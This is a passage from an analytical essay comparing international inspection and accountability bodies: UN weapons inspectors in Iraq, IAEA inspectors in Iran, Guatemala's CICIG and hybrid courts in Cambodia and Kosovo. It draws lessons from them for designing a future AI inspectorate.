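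In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The most damaging account, in the Washington Post, said that American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and listened to the Iraqi military for three years without telling UNSCOM. Much of this reporting relied on unnamed officials, and the Arms Control Association was still writing of "allegations" when the Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December. But UNSCOM certainly depended on governments for intelligence, and it clearly found it hard to refuse favours to the agencies that supplied it.

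These reports make Butler's "red herring" remark harder to defend. If the reports were right, Aziz had identified a real risk, although expelling the Americans would not have removed it. A listening device works without its owner in the country, and a British or Australian inspector could also have passed information to Washington. Rules on who could install equipment and who received the data would have protected Iraq better.

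### A new inspectorate with its own staff

UNSCOM never worked in Iraq again after the United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. The United Nations' *UNMOVIC* fact sheet states that UNMOVIC's staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees. The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* made them subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. It also asked that they be recruited from the "broadest possible geographical base".

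Under the new rules, governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could not expect any in return, and a small share of Iraq's own oil revenue paid for the inspections. UNMOVIC's staff were therefore not paid by ministries at home and had no official reason to report to them. An inspector could still break the rules or hope for a government job afterwards.

Blix also recruited and trained people before he had anywhere to send them. By late 2000 UNMOVIC had a core staff of 43 from 20 countries and had begun its second training course, in France, according to UNMOVIC (2000). That was about two people per nationality, compared with five at UNSCOM. UNMOVIC kept a roster of the people it had trained and sent them a newsletter. A roster lets an inspectorate avoid the high cost of permanent experts, and common training gives recruits from different governments the same methods. But the experts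 still work for other employers, so doubts about those employers remain.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out for almost three years, even though the Security Council had largely met its complaint about who employed them. Iraq expressed its "total rejection" of the new arrangement, and three of the Council's five permanent members abstained in the vote on it, the Acronym Institute reports. When the Council approved Blix's staffing plan in April 2000, Iraq gave no sign of changing its mind, according to USINFO (2000). Iraq may have had reasons unrelated to staffing, since the resolution still tied relief from sanctions to the inspectors' reports.

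Hans Blix's UN inspectors finally arrived in Iraq in November 2002. He told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had opened every site his teams wanted to see, promptly in all but one case. By mid-February they had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. But Iraq initially obstructed surveillance flights, and its scientists were reluctant to be interviewed without an official present.

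By the time Iraq admitted UNMOVIC in 2002, American troops were gathering near its borders and the Security Council had offered it a "final opportunity" to disarm. UNMOVIC's staffing rules had not changed since 2000, when Iraq refused it entry, so the threat of invasion explains Iraq's decision much better than staffing does. UNSCOM's history supports this. In early 1998, when the United States and Britain were threatening to bomb, Iraq agreed, at least briefly, to let UNSCOM's borrowed staff into presidential sites it had kept closed, provided that diplomats went too.

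UNMOVIC's independence may still have helped, because Iraq might have found it harder to readmit UNSCOM, which it had accused of spying. That can't be tested, since nobody sent UNSCOM back under the threat of invasion. In any case, Iraq's cooperation with UNMOVIC in those months was compliance rather than acceptance. The inspectors left in March 2003, days before the invasion, so nobody learned whether Iraq would have kept admitting them if the troops had gone home.

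### How a state refuses an IAEA inspector

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but each country decides which of them to admit. The rules come from a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Countries without nuclear weapons base their own agreements with the agency on this model.

The director general first writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the director general can "designate" the person, who joins the pool of inspectors for that country. The state must then issue any visa quickly. The later articles of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* also allow the state to send an escort on inspections, provided the escort doesn't cause delays.

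A state can object to an inspector when the agency proposes them or at any later time, and the model agreement does not require it to give a reason. If the state asks for an inspector's removal after accepting them, the director general must withdraw the designation immediately and the agency must propose somebody else. An inspector can therefore lose access halfway through an awkward investigation.

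If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors for "appropriate action". The Board can call on the state to take any action it considers essential and urgent. If the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. INFCIRC/153 doesn't specify how many refusals count as "repeated", and no penalty is automatic. A state with enough support on the Board can therefore refuse inspectors for some time with few consequences.

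### Iran's exclusions in 2023

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, shortly after removing another. Grossi (2023) said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that the country had now removed about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. The removed inspectors were experts in uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb.

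Iran gave two different reasons for excluding the inspectors. Its foreign ministry called the decision a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said the inspectors came from three European countries that had behaved harshly towards Iran. He also accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas", according to Davenport's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023). Unlike the complaint about governments, this accusation would need an example of an inspector's misconduct, and neither Davenport nor the IAEA reports that he gave one.

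Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a diplomat in Vienna who said that Iran had removed every French and German inspector, and that the pool of inspectors for Iran already contained no Americans or Britons. If so, nationality had affected who could work there well before the public dispute.

Grossi accepted that the agreement formally permitted the withdrawals, but he objected to their effect on inspections and to Iran's reasoning. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) calls it "extreme and unjustified" to punish inspectors for what their governments had said, because this makes the agency's technical work depend on politics. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights and that the agency's concern had no legal basis, though he was "exploring possibilities" to meet its request.

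The excluded inspectors worked for the agency, not for the French or German governments, but Iran treated them as representatives of those governments. UNMOVIC's main remedy, taking staff off their governments' payrolls, therefore does not protect inspectors if the host wants to retaliate against their home governments.

The Board was slow to respond. It took no action in November 2023 and did not call on Iran to reverse the withdrawals until June 2024, according to IAEA (2024). In November 2024, Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. Grossi welcomed this, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, pointed out that Iran had still not reversed its decision. By then the experts had been out of the country for 14 months.

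### From partial to near-total exclusion

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States did the same on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a country could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

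In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for restarting inspections at all declared sites. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* explains that access would follow internal procedures that Iran had recently adopted. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a new resolution demanding information about its uranium, but it did not close every site to inspectors. They had visited each undamaged facility at least once since the attacks, according to a confidential IAEA report of February 2026 described in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

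On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June but to no other declared facility. The IAEA can no longer say where Iran keeps the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it had when the first attacks began. The agency estimates that this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

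Iran now defends its position on grounds of war, safety and law. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He cited treaty-law rules that excuse a state when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally, and pointed out that the IAEA itself had first stopped the inspections, for safety reasons. He also insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

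In November, Iran's deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out giving the International Atomic Energy Agency access to the sites that had been hit until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He suspected that the agency wanted to inspect the sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

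The IAEA asked Iran that month to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said Grossi had made clear that no technical obstacle now prevented inspections and that his staff were ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors had still visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Najafi replied that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

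Iran's safety argument is strong during bombing, and the IAEA acted on the same concern. The argument is weaker for undamaged laboratories and reactors, especially because Iran let inspectors into them in the months between the two wars.

Gharibabadi's suspicion is more reasonable than it first seems. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to pass what it learns to other states, but allows specific information to go to the Board where necessary. Recruiting inspectors from different countries would not solve this, because the American delegation to the Board would still learn from a report on a bombed enrichment hall how much damage the bombs had done.

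### Nationality or inspection

A government that objects only to certain nationalities should let other people do the same work. Iraq offered this in October 1997, but its later refusal of UNMOVIC casts doubt on the offer, or at least shows that nationality was not its only objection. Iran came closer in 2023, when it kept about two-thirds of the most experienced group of inspectors. If it was trying to remove all expertise in enrichment, it left much of that expertise in place. Eslami claimed that Iran had accepted 120 inspectors, according to Iran International.

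Nationality alone can't explain the 2023 exclusions either, because Iran had been told these inspectors' nationalities when it accepted them. By Iran's own account, their governments' behaviour had changed since then, so retaliation is the most likely motive. An inspectorate could avoid this kind of exclusion only by employing nobody from a country that might criticise the host, which would rule out many experts and reward the host for its threats.

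Iran was also resisting inspection itself in 2023. It let the IAEA install cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts but would not hand over the recordings, and it had not explained uranium particles at two undeclared sites. Inspectors of any nationality would have faced these obstacles. Eslami told Grossi to expect little progress on their agreement for extra monitoring while sanctions remained. By 2026 the dispute was entirely about access, and Najafi's September speech contained no complaint about any inspector's nationality.

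When a host country rejects an inspector, the best evidence of its reason is often how it treats the replacement. A host that excludes a French enrichment expert but promptly accepts an equally skilled Indonesian objects to France. If it also rejects the Indonesian, or takes a year to reply, it probably objects to the inspection. A public record of refusals would therefore be more useful if it listed each rejected inspector's expertise and how long the host took to accept someone comparable.

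### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil staff their nuclear inspectorate differently, with inspectors from each country checking facilities in the other. They founded the joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes.

Many of these inspectors come from the two countries' own nuclear institutions, so ABACC relies on people with the kind of ties to their home countries that made UNSCOM suspect. But both governments know whose interests the visiting inspectors have in mind, and each sends its own inspectors to the other. Neither can object to foreign inspectors without undermining its own right to inspect. A Brazilian expert also has good reason to look hard for hidden Argentine material, while an international civil servant from a distant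 country might not.

Other countries have less reason to trust mutual inspection, because two neighbours on good terms could overlook each other's violations and outsiders would have no inspectors of their own. Mutual inspection was enough for Argentina and Brazil to reassure each other, but they needed international inspectors to reassure everyone else. In 1991 they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA also inspects their facilities and draws its own conclusions.

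## The UN-backed anti-corruption commission in Guatemala

Unlike Iraq, Guatemala asked the United Nations for help, in its case to deal with its own criminals. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, its Spanish initials) investigated corruption and organised crime there from 2007 to 2019. The UN appointed its foreign head, and Guatemalan prosecutors took its cases to Guatemalan judges. The public trusted it more than the country's own courts and police, but a president it was investigating ended its work.

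Guatemalans found it hard to prosecute the country's clandestine security groups alone. The groups formed during the civil war of 1960 to 1996 and afterwards turned to crime for profit, with allies in the police and the courts. An analyst told IPS in 2006 that they had in effect "established a parallel state". By one estimate, fewer than one in ten criminal cases ended in a conviction.

### The design that failed and the one that replaced it

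Guatemala first asked for a commission in April 2003. The draft agreement, which the human rights group Equipo Nizkor reproduces, was aimed at groups that threatened human rights defenders, judges, witnesses and labour activists. *Untouchable Forces* (Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz, 2020) explains that the commission's foreign prosecutors could have brought cases in Guatemalan courts on their own. The Constitutional Court found the plan unconstitutional for that reason in 2004.

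The UN and Guatemala signed a new agreement in December 2006, and the Guatemalan Congress ratified it in 2007. Foreigners could still investigate, but a Guatemalan prosecutor had to open the case. CICIG could then join as a *querellante adhesivo*, or private prosecutor, and could introduce evidence and file motions alongside the state's prosecutor. This role already existed in Guatemala's code of criminal procedure.

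Like the American warrants for chemical weapons inspections, this put a national official between foreigners and the use of state power. The drawback in Guatemala was that CICIG depended on the chief prosecutor, who could decline to open a case.

The table gives the other main terms, from the United Nations (2006) text of the agreement.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Leadership | The UN Secretary-General appoints the commissioner. An international official runs the secretariat. |
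| Staff | The commissioner recruits both foreigners and Guatemalans. |
| Access | Staff may enter any state premises, including military sites and prisons, without notice, subject to the constitution. Officials must answer requests for documents without delay. |
| Money | Foreign donors pay voluntarily. Guatemala provides offices. |
| Immunity | The commissioner has a diplomat's immunity. Other international staff cannot be arrested, or sued or prosecuted for their official acts. |
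| Duration | Two years, renewable by written agreement. |
| Early withdrawal | The UN may leave if Guatemala doesn't cooperate, fails to pass laws against the clandestine groups, or if donors give too little. Guatemala has no matching right. |

Guatemala had no say in choosing the commissioner and, unlike a country that hosts IAEA inspectors, could not refuse individual staff. Its main leverage was the decision every two years on whether to renew the mandate. This worked well enough for a decade, and the two sides extended the mandate each time it was due to expire. But a government with a grievance could not take a milder step, such as rejecting one investigator, so it had to either tolerate the commission as it was or try to remove it.

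### A foreign-led body with mostly Guatemalan staff

CICIG had about 148 staff in 2015, of whom 80, or 54%, were Guatemalan. The others came from 13 countries, mostly in Latin America. These figures cover all employees, so the share of foreigners among the investigators and lawyers may have been higher. People thought of CICIG as international because of who led it, who paid for it and whose name was on it, and the Guatemalans on its staff don't seem to have changed that.

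The commission's foreign staff were harder to threaten because they had no relatives in Guatemala, according to an Open Society Justice Initiative report quoted by Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz. Iván Velásquez, the commissioner during the later conflict, had previously investigated Colombian politicians with links to paramilitary groups. The foreign staff also brought methods that were unfamiliar in Guatemala. Guatemalan investigators could not use wiretaps before 2009, and cases often relied on witnesses, whom criminals could bribe or kill.

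Much of CICIG's daily work went through a special unit of the Public Prosecutor's Office, later called FECI. Its members were Guatemalan prosecutors who answered to the head of that office, but CICIG selected and trained them. According to several outside reviews, FECI got better at preparing evidence and arguing cases. There is less evidence that these improvements spread to other prosecutors, and some analysts thought CICIG's trust in one unit had prevented it.

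Over 12 years, CICIG and the prosecutors opened more than 120 high-profile investigations. CICIG's final report counted 1,540 people involved, and courts had convicted 400 of them (26%) by the time the commission closed. CICIG put the conviction rate for all crimes between 2005 and 2014 at about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different crimes and some of CICIG's defendants were presumably still awaiting trial.

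CICIG could only advise on judicial appointments, so its influence over them depended on Congress. It once objected to six of the 13 candidates for the Supreme Court, and Congress appointed three of those six anyway. But Congress rejected all 30 appeals court candidates whom CICIG or local campaign groups opposed. "All the final decisions were Guatemalan," said Carlos Castresana, the first commissioner. In Ukraine, foreign experts later gained the right to vote on such appointments. *The Creation of the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala* (Kennis, 2012) describes CICIG's institutional reforms as piecemeal but significant.

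### The customs case and the rise in trust

For years most Guatemalans paid the commission (CICIG) little attention. In 2010 about 26% of people in a national survey did not know what it was. Then, in April 2015, CICIG and the prosecutors revealed a corruption network in the customs service that involved at least 40 officials. Large protests followed, and President Otto Pérez Molina resigned within months. By 2019 only 5% had not heard of CICIG.

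Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz surveyed 1,200 people face to face in October 2015, soon after the resignation, and found that 74% trusted CICIG in Guatemala City and 67% elsewhere. The best later figures come from LAPOP, a polling project at Vanderbilt University that runs the AmericasBarometer surveys. LAPOP asks people to rate their trust in an institution from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a lot) and counts 5 to 7 as trust. The 2017 column below comes mainly from Zechmeister and Azpuru's *¿Cuál es la opinión pública en relación a la corrupción, la CICIG* (2017). The 2019 column and the earlier police figure come from Azpuru's *Primera Aproximación* (2019).

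| Institution | February to May 2017 (1,546 people) | January to March 2019 (1,596 people) |
|---|---|---|
| CICIG | 70.6% | Over 50% |
| Public Prosecutor's Office | 53.9% | No more than 47% |
| Constitutional Court | 42.8% | No more than 47% |
| Supreme Court | Not asked | 34.6% |
| National police | 34.3% | 31.0% |

Guatemalans trusted CICIG more than any national justice institution in both survey years, although its lead had shrunk by 2019. Trust in the prosecutors also fell, so the decline in trust in CICIG may not have been a reaction to its foreign staff. President Jimmy Morales had spent much of the time between the surveys attacking the commission, and CICIG blamed him for the decline. That explanation is plausible but hard to test with two surveys.

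Foreign leadership evidently did not stop Guatemalans from trusting CICIG. It is harder to know whether it helped, because CICIG also had a famous success, more money per case than an ordinary prosecutor, and far fewer chances to disappoint people. Few people ever dealt with CICIG in person, whereas almost every Guatemalan who has been robbed has a view of the police.

The 2015 survey included an experiment that addresses part of this problem. All respondents read about an invented case in which criminals had murdered two witnesses, apparently after a tip from police officers. Some read that the investigators came from CICIG, some that CICIG was working with the Public Prosecutor's Office, and the rest read only about "investigators". Mentioning CICIG added 0.58 points on a seven-point scale to people's confidence that the murderers would be identified, but only 0.22 points to their confidence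 in a conviction. Adding the Guatemalan prosecutors made no clear difference to either answer.

People who read that CICIG had been successful did not trust Guatemalan institutions more, and were 8 percentage points less likely to want the national government to handle a crime wave in their neighbourhood. Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz take this as a sign that a successful foreign body may weaken the state's own standing, but they also report that their effects were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. The loss of significance is surprising for the 0.58-point effect, which is five times its standard error, but it is a good reason to treat the 8-point drop as only suggestive.

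### The president under investigation

Morales, a newcomer to politics, won the 2015 election with 67% of the vote while the public was still angry about the customs case. As a candidate, he had supported CICIG. By August 2017, CICIG and the Public Prosecutor's Office were questioning the legality of donations to his campaign and had asked the authorities to lift his immunity from prosecution.

On 27 August he declared Velásquez persona non grata and ordered him out of the country. The Constitutional Court quickly suspended the expulsion. The government later refused to let Velásquez and some of his international staff back into Guatemala, which CICIG said also violated the court's rulings. The commission kept working while its head was abroad.

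Morales announced the end of the agreement on 7 January 2019 and accused CICIG of illegal acts, abuse of authority and breaches of the constitution. Surf Wiki's *International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala* records that the business elite approved of his decision, the UN rejected it and the highest court ruled against him. CICIG therefore stayed until 3 September 2019, when its mandate expired without being renewed.

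The Congressional Research Service's *Guatemala* describes tensions between the government and much of the international community over the efforts to remove CICIG. The United States suspended military aid in March 2019, but the Congressional Research Service attributes the suspension to Guatemala's misuse of US-supplied armoured vehicles.

Two weeks after Morales's announcement, LAPOP's interviewers asked people how far they agreed that he should end CICIG's mandate immediately, again on a seven-point scale. In response, 46.8% disagreed, 43.1% agreed, and 10.1% chose the midpoint. With a sample of this size, the gap is too small to show that opponents of the closure outnumbered supporters. Opponents felt somewhat more strongly, since 26.6% chose the strongest disagreement and 18.1% the strongest agreement.

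More than half the public trusted CICIG, but less than half opposed closing it immediately. Some of those who trusted it must have been neutral about closing it or content to see it go. They may have thought that 12 years was enough, or that the quarrel over the commission was doing the country more harm than the commission was doing good. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers, because some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. CICIG publicised a poll in which 72% supported its work. This needn't conflict with the lower opposition to closing it, because it is easier to support a body's work than to support keeping it against the president's wishes.

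Morales won his dispute with CICIG despite being unpopular. CID Gallup's *Estudio de Opinión Pública Guatemala #86* (2019) surveyed 1,747 people in May 2019, four months before CICIG closed, and found that 29% approved of his work as president and 62% disapproved. In January 2018 the same pollster had found 47% approving. More people named government corruption as the country's main problem than anything else.

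### The critics' case

Morales's objections are easy to dismiss because he was under investigation, but some of CICIG's critics had better arguments than he did.

One objection was about sovereignty. Guatemalans elect their president and Congress, but a UN official in New York chose the commissioner, who could investigate both. No Guatemalan voter or court could remove the commissioner. CICIG's defenders answered that Guatemala had requested the body, that its Congress had ratified the agreement and that Guatemalan judges decided every case. This is a good reply to the claim that outsiders imposed CICIG, but a weaker one to a government elected nine years after Guatemala signed the agreement, which might reasonably ask how long an earlier government's consent should last.

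When Morales tried to end the agreement, its two-year term had less than eight months left, and he could have let it lapse without defying any court. His hurry is difficult to explain by concern for sovereignty alone, but it is consistent with the fact that prosecutors were examining his campaign.

Critics also accused CICIG of selective prosecution. It was selective in one sense, since Castresana said it took cases that would otherwise fail and whose outcome the public would notice, to show that nobody was above the law. With 148 staff, it could not take every case, and its targets included drug traffickers, police officers and two elected presidents in a row, which doesn't suggest loyalty to one party. But if a commission chooses cases partly for their publicity, anyone it charges can claim that publicity was the reason. That claim would have been harder to defend if someone other than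 the investigators had applied published criteria to choose the cases.

The complaint about pretrial detention is more serious for the people concerned. Suspects in the large corruption cases could spend a long time in jail before a verdict. CICIG could reply that Guatemalan judges ordered the detentions and that slow courts caused the delays. But CICIG filed motions as a private prosecutor, so it shares some responsibility for what happened in those cases. About three-quarters of the people in its investigations had not been convicted when it left. The conviction figures don't show how many of them were detained or for how long, and the complaint can't be judged fairly without that information.

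An AI inspectorate would face a version of this problem if it could suspend a model while it investigated. The company would lose customers even if the inspectors found nothing wrong. Limiting suspensions to a short period and allowing a quick appeal to a national court would remove a grievance that hostile politicians could use against the inspectorate, whatever the inspectors' nationality.

CICIG spent about $20 million a year, which foreign donors paid through a UN trust fund. The agreement let the UN withdraw if donations ran short, so donor governments had some power over whether the commission survived, which Guatemalan taxpayers did not have. The argument for foreign funding is that politicians under investigation should not control the investigators' budget. That is a reason to keep the budget out of the government's control, but it doesn't require all the money to come from abroad.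 Iraq's own oil revenue, for example, paid for UNMOVIC's inspections.

Opinions also differ on how much CICIG benefited Guatemala. The International Crisis Group estimated that CICIG's work had cut homicides by around 5% a year between 2007 and 2017. IBI Consultants doubts that CICIG was the main cause of the decline, since homicides were also falling in El Salvador and Honduras. It also questions how long CICIG's effect on the justice system would last.

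### What trust could not protect

Public trust probably made it politically riskier to attack CICIG, but the Constitutional Court visibly kept the commission in the country. The court's rulings gave CICIG two more years after the first attempt to expel Velásquez. The court, which was less trusted than CICIG, could protect the existing mandate but not create a new one.

The mandate could be renewed only if the president's government agreed, and the public had no part in the decision. Guatemala held a presidential election in June 2019, but the winner would not take office until after the mandate had expired, so voters who wanted to keep CICIG could not elect someone in time to save it. A mandate that ran until a year after the next election would have given them that chance, and an AI inspectorate could easily schedule its renewals that way. Another option is to require a vote in parliament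 to end a mandate as well as to start one.

CICIG's foreign staff could go home, and the agreement had given them immunity that, for official acts, continued after they left. Guatemalan employees had only the government's promise in the agreement to protect them from threats and reprisals. The FECI prosecutors were not CICIG employees, and they stayed in an office whose head could dismiss them. After CICIG's departure, that office removed FECI's chief, who fled the country. Other prosecutors and judges who had worked on the cases went into exile or faced charges. A court later convicted Pérez Molina over the customs fraud, but several other large cases collapsed.

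Guatemala had also promised that, after CICIG's work ended, it would keep witnesses and others who had helped the commission safe. Nobody could enforce this promise, because the agreement left disputes to negotiation and CICIG no longer existed to raise one.

Using national staff can help make a foreign body acceptable, but it also puts those staff at risk. Guatemalan prosecutors gave CICIG its constitutional basis, and some of them were prosecuted or went into exile after it left. People considering work for an AI inspectorate in their own country would have reason to ask what would happen to them if the government withdrew its support. The inspectorate could offer them legal defence or a job abroad, but these commitments would need separate funding that continues after its mandate ends.

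Honduras offers a limited test of whether CICIG's strong position led to its closure. In 2015 the Honduran government and the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas, announced a similar mission, MACCIH, which was also invited in to fight corruption. According to Matanock and Garbiras-Díaz, MACCIH ended up without permission to investigate cases on its own, so it challenged sovereignty less. It still lasted less time than CICIG and also closed when the two sides failed to agree on a renewal, so weaker powers evidently did not guarantee a longer stay. In both countries, the politicians whom the mission might investigate had a say in whether it continued. That seems to explain the closures better than the share of foreigners on the staff does, though two cases can't settle the question.

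## Courts with national and international judges in Cambodia and Kosovo

Foreigners served as judges in the Cambodia and Kosovo courts, whereas CICIG's foreign investigators had to take their cases to Guatemalan judges. Most of the judges at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC) were Cambodian. The ECCC tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled the country from 1975 to 1979. The Kosovo Specialist Chambers belong to Kosovo's legal system, but they sit in The Hague and all their judges and prosecutors are foreign. Lawyers call both courts "hybrid" because they mix national and international elements.

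### Four votes out of five

The Khmer Rouge killed more than 1.5 million Cambodians. Cambodia lacked the money and the expertise in international law to hold the trials alone, according to Lee (2025). In June 2003, it agreed with the UN on how outsiders would take part in them.

The agreement paired Cambodians with foreigners at almost every level. A UN report lists a Cambodian and an international prosecutor, a Cambodian and an international investigating judge, and a Cambodian director of administration with an international deputy. The Trial Chamber had three Cambodian judges and two foreign ones, and the Supreme Court Chamber, which heard appeals, had four and three. According to the UN General Assembly's text of the agreement, Cambodia's Supreme Council of the Magistracy appointed the foreign judges, but only from nominees put forward by the UN Secretary-General.

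The Cambodian majority could not decide cases alone because the court required a supermajority, a rule that UN member states had proposed during the negotiations, according to Just Security's *ECCC Winding Down in Cambodia*. Any decision needed four of five votes in the Trial Chamber and five of seven in the Supreme Court Chamber.

ECCC's *How will the judges reach decisions?* explains that every decision needed the support of both Cambodian and foreign judges. At trial, the three Cambodian judges needed at least one foreign vote to convict, and the two foreign judges needed at least two Cambodian votes. On appeal, the four Cambodian judges needed one foreign vote, and the three foreign judges needed two Cambodian votes.

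The foreign judges had a decisive vote, but they could block a decision only if they all agreed. If one foreign trial judge sided with the three Cambodian judges, the decision had the four votes it needed, and the other foreign judge could not block it.

The rule also guarded against politically motivated convictions better than against politically motivated acquittals. A government that controlled all three Cambodian trial judges could not have an enemy convicted without a foreign judge's vote. To save a friend, it needed to influence only two of the three, since any two judges could prevent a conviction.

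### How cases 003 and 004 stalled

The court's first two cases led to three convictions. The last judgment came in September 2022, when the Supreme Court Chamber upheld the life sentence of Khieu Samphan, a leading figure in the regime, for genocide and other crimes (Ciorciari, in *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan*). The government had accepted these trials of prominent figures, but Prime Minister Hun Sen, a former Khmer Rouge officer, publicly opposed Cases 003 and 004, which concerned suspects who had held lower posts. He warned that more prosecutions could lead to another civil war.

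The international prosecutor wanted to pursue these suspects, and the Cambodian prosecutor did not. Their dispute went to the Pre-Trial Chamber, where the three Cambodian and two foreign judges again needed four votes for a decision but did not reach that number. Under the court's rules, an investigation went ahead unless four judges voted to stop it, so the investigations began.

The same split returned when the investigations ended. For three of the suspects, the international investigating judge ordered a trial and the Cambodian one dismissed the case. Neither order got four votes in the Pre-Trial Chamber, and the judges disagreed about what the default rule now required. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court Chamber ended all three cases without a trial because there was no enforceable indictment.

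New Mandala's *Disagreements and design flaws at Cambodia's Khmer Rouge Tribunal* pointed out that the rule could hurt the accused too. If fewer than four Pre-Trial Chamber judges agree, a suspect who appeals against an investigating judge's order gets no decision.

The deadlock does not prove that the Cambodian officials were following Hun Sen's instructions. The court could try only senior leaders and those most responsible for the crimes, and lawyers could honestly disagree about whether these suspects qualified. Both investigating judges agreed that a fourth suspect, Im Chaem, did not. But legal disagreement alone is an unlikely explanation when officials split by nationality at one stage after another and the prime minister has publicly said what outcome he wants. Outsiders also had limited means of judging for themselves, because the court declassified key documents from the two cases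 only in 2025, according to the ECCC's *The Court Report 2025*.

A mixed panel on AI would need to agree in advance what happens if it deadlocks. If four of five members must vote to let a company release a model, any two can keep it off the market, whereas if four must vote to stop a release, any two can let a dangerous model through. The deadlock rule could therefore matter more than most of the argument about how many seats each side gets.

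### What Cambodians knew about the court

The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed Cambodians about the court twice. In September 2008, before the first trial, interviewers questioned 1,000 adults in 250 randomly chosen villages (Human Rights Center's *So We Will Never Forget*). According to KI-Media (2009), 39% had no knowledge of the court, 46% had limited knowledge and 15% had some.

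Having both Cambodian and international judges can't have done much to make the court more acceptable to the 39% who knew nothing about it. Many of those with limited knowledge may not have known how the court divided its seats either. At that stage, the majority of Cambodian judges could have mattered to the government and to lawyers, but hardly to most of the public.

For *After the First Trial*, Vinck, Pham and colleagues repeated the survey in December 2010 with another 1,000 randomly selected adults. The court had made its first conviction that July, of the prison chief known as Duch. The two surveys can show how views of the court changed around its first verdict, but they can't isolate the effect of the Cambodian judges, because nobody was asked about an otherwise identical court without them.

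### A Kosovo court without judges from Kosovo

Kosovo's court tries people whom much of the country admires. In the 1998–1999 war, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) fought Serbian and Yugoslav forces, which committed massacres and drove most of Kosovo's ethnic Albanians from their homes. Albanians are a large majority of Kosovo's population, and many regard the KLA as liberators. Several KLA leaders later ran the country.

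In January 2011 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a report by the Swiss politician Dick Marty that accused KLA members of serious crimes against Serbs, other minorities and Albanian opponents. An EU task force investigated and announced in 2014 that it had enough evidence to charge senior KLA figures, though not for organ trafficking, the report's most notorious allegation.

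The EU and the United States then asked Kosovo to accept a special court, which EU officials had designed. *The Kosovo Specialist Court and Transitional Justice* (Schenkel, 2021) reports that parliament approved the plan by 89 votes to 22, although the prime minister, the former KLA leader Hashim Thaçi, called it "the biggest injustice and insult" to Kosovo. The EU made the court a condition of progress towards membership, but the necessary constitutional amendment still failed in July 2015. Parliament passed it in August, after repeated warnings that the UN Security Council would otherwise create a court itself.

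Thaçi later said he had supported the court only because he was "under great pressure from the international community", according to LSE's *The EU contradictory stance and the Kosovo Specialist Chambers* (2018). Kosovo had formally consented, with two parliamentary votes and a change to its constitution, but the head of its government did not accept the court even when he voted for it.

The founders excluded local judges and prosecutors mainly because of witness intimidation. Witnesses had been intimidated in every earlier investigation of the KLA, whether run by the Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague, the UN, the EU or local prosecutors. Officials also expected heavy political interference in any domestic trial. The prosecutor's staff must come from an EU country or from Canada, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey or the United States.

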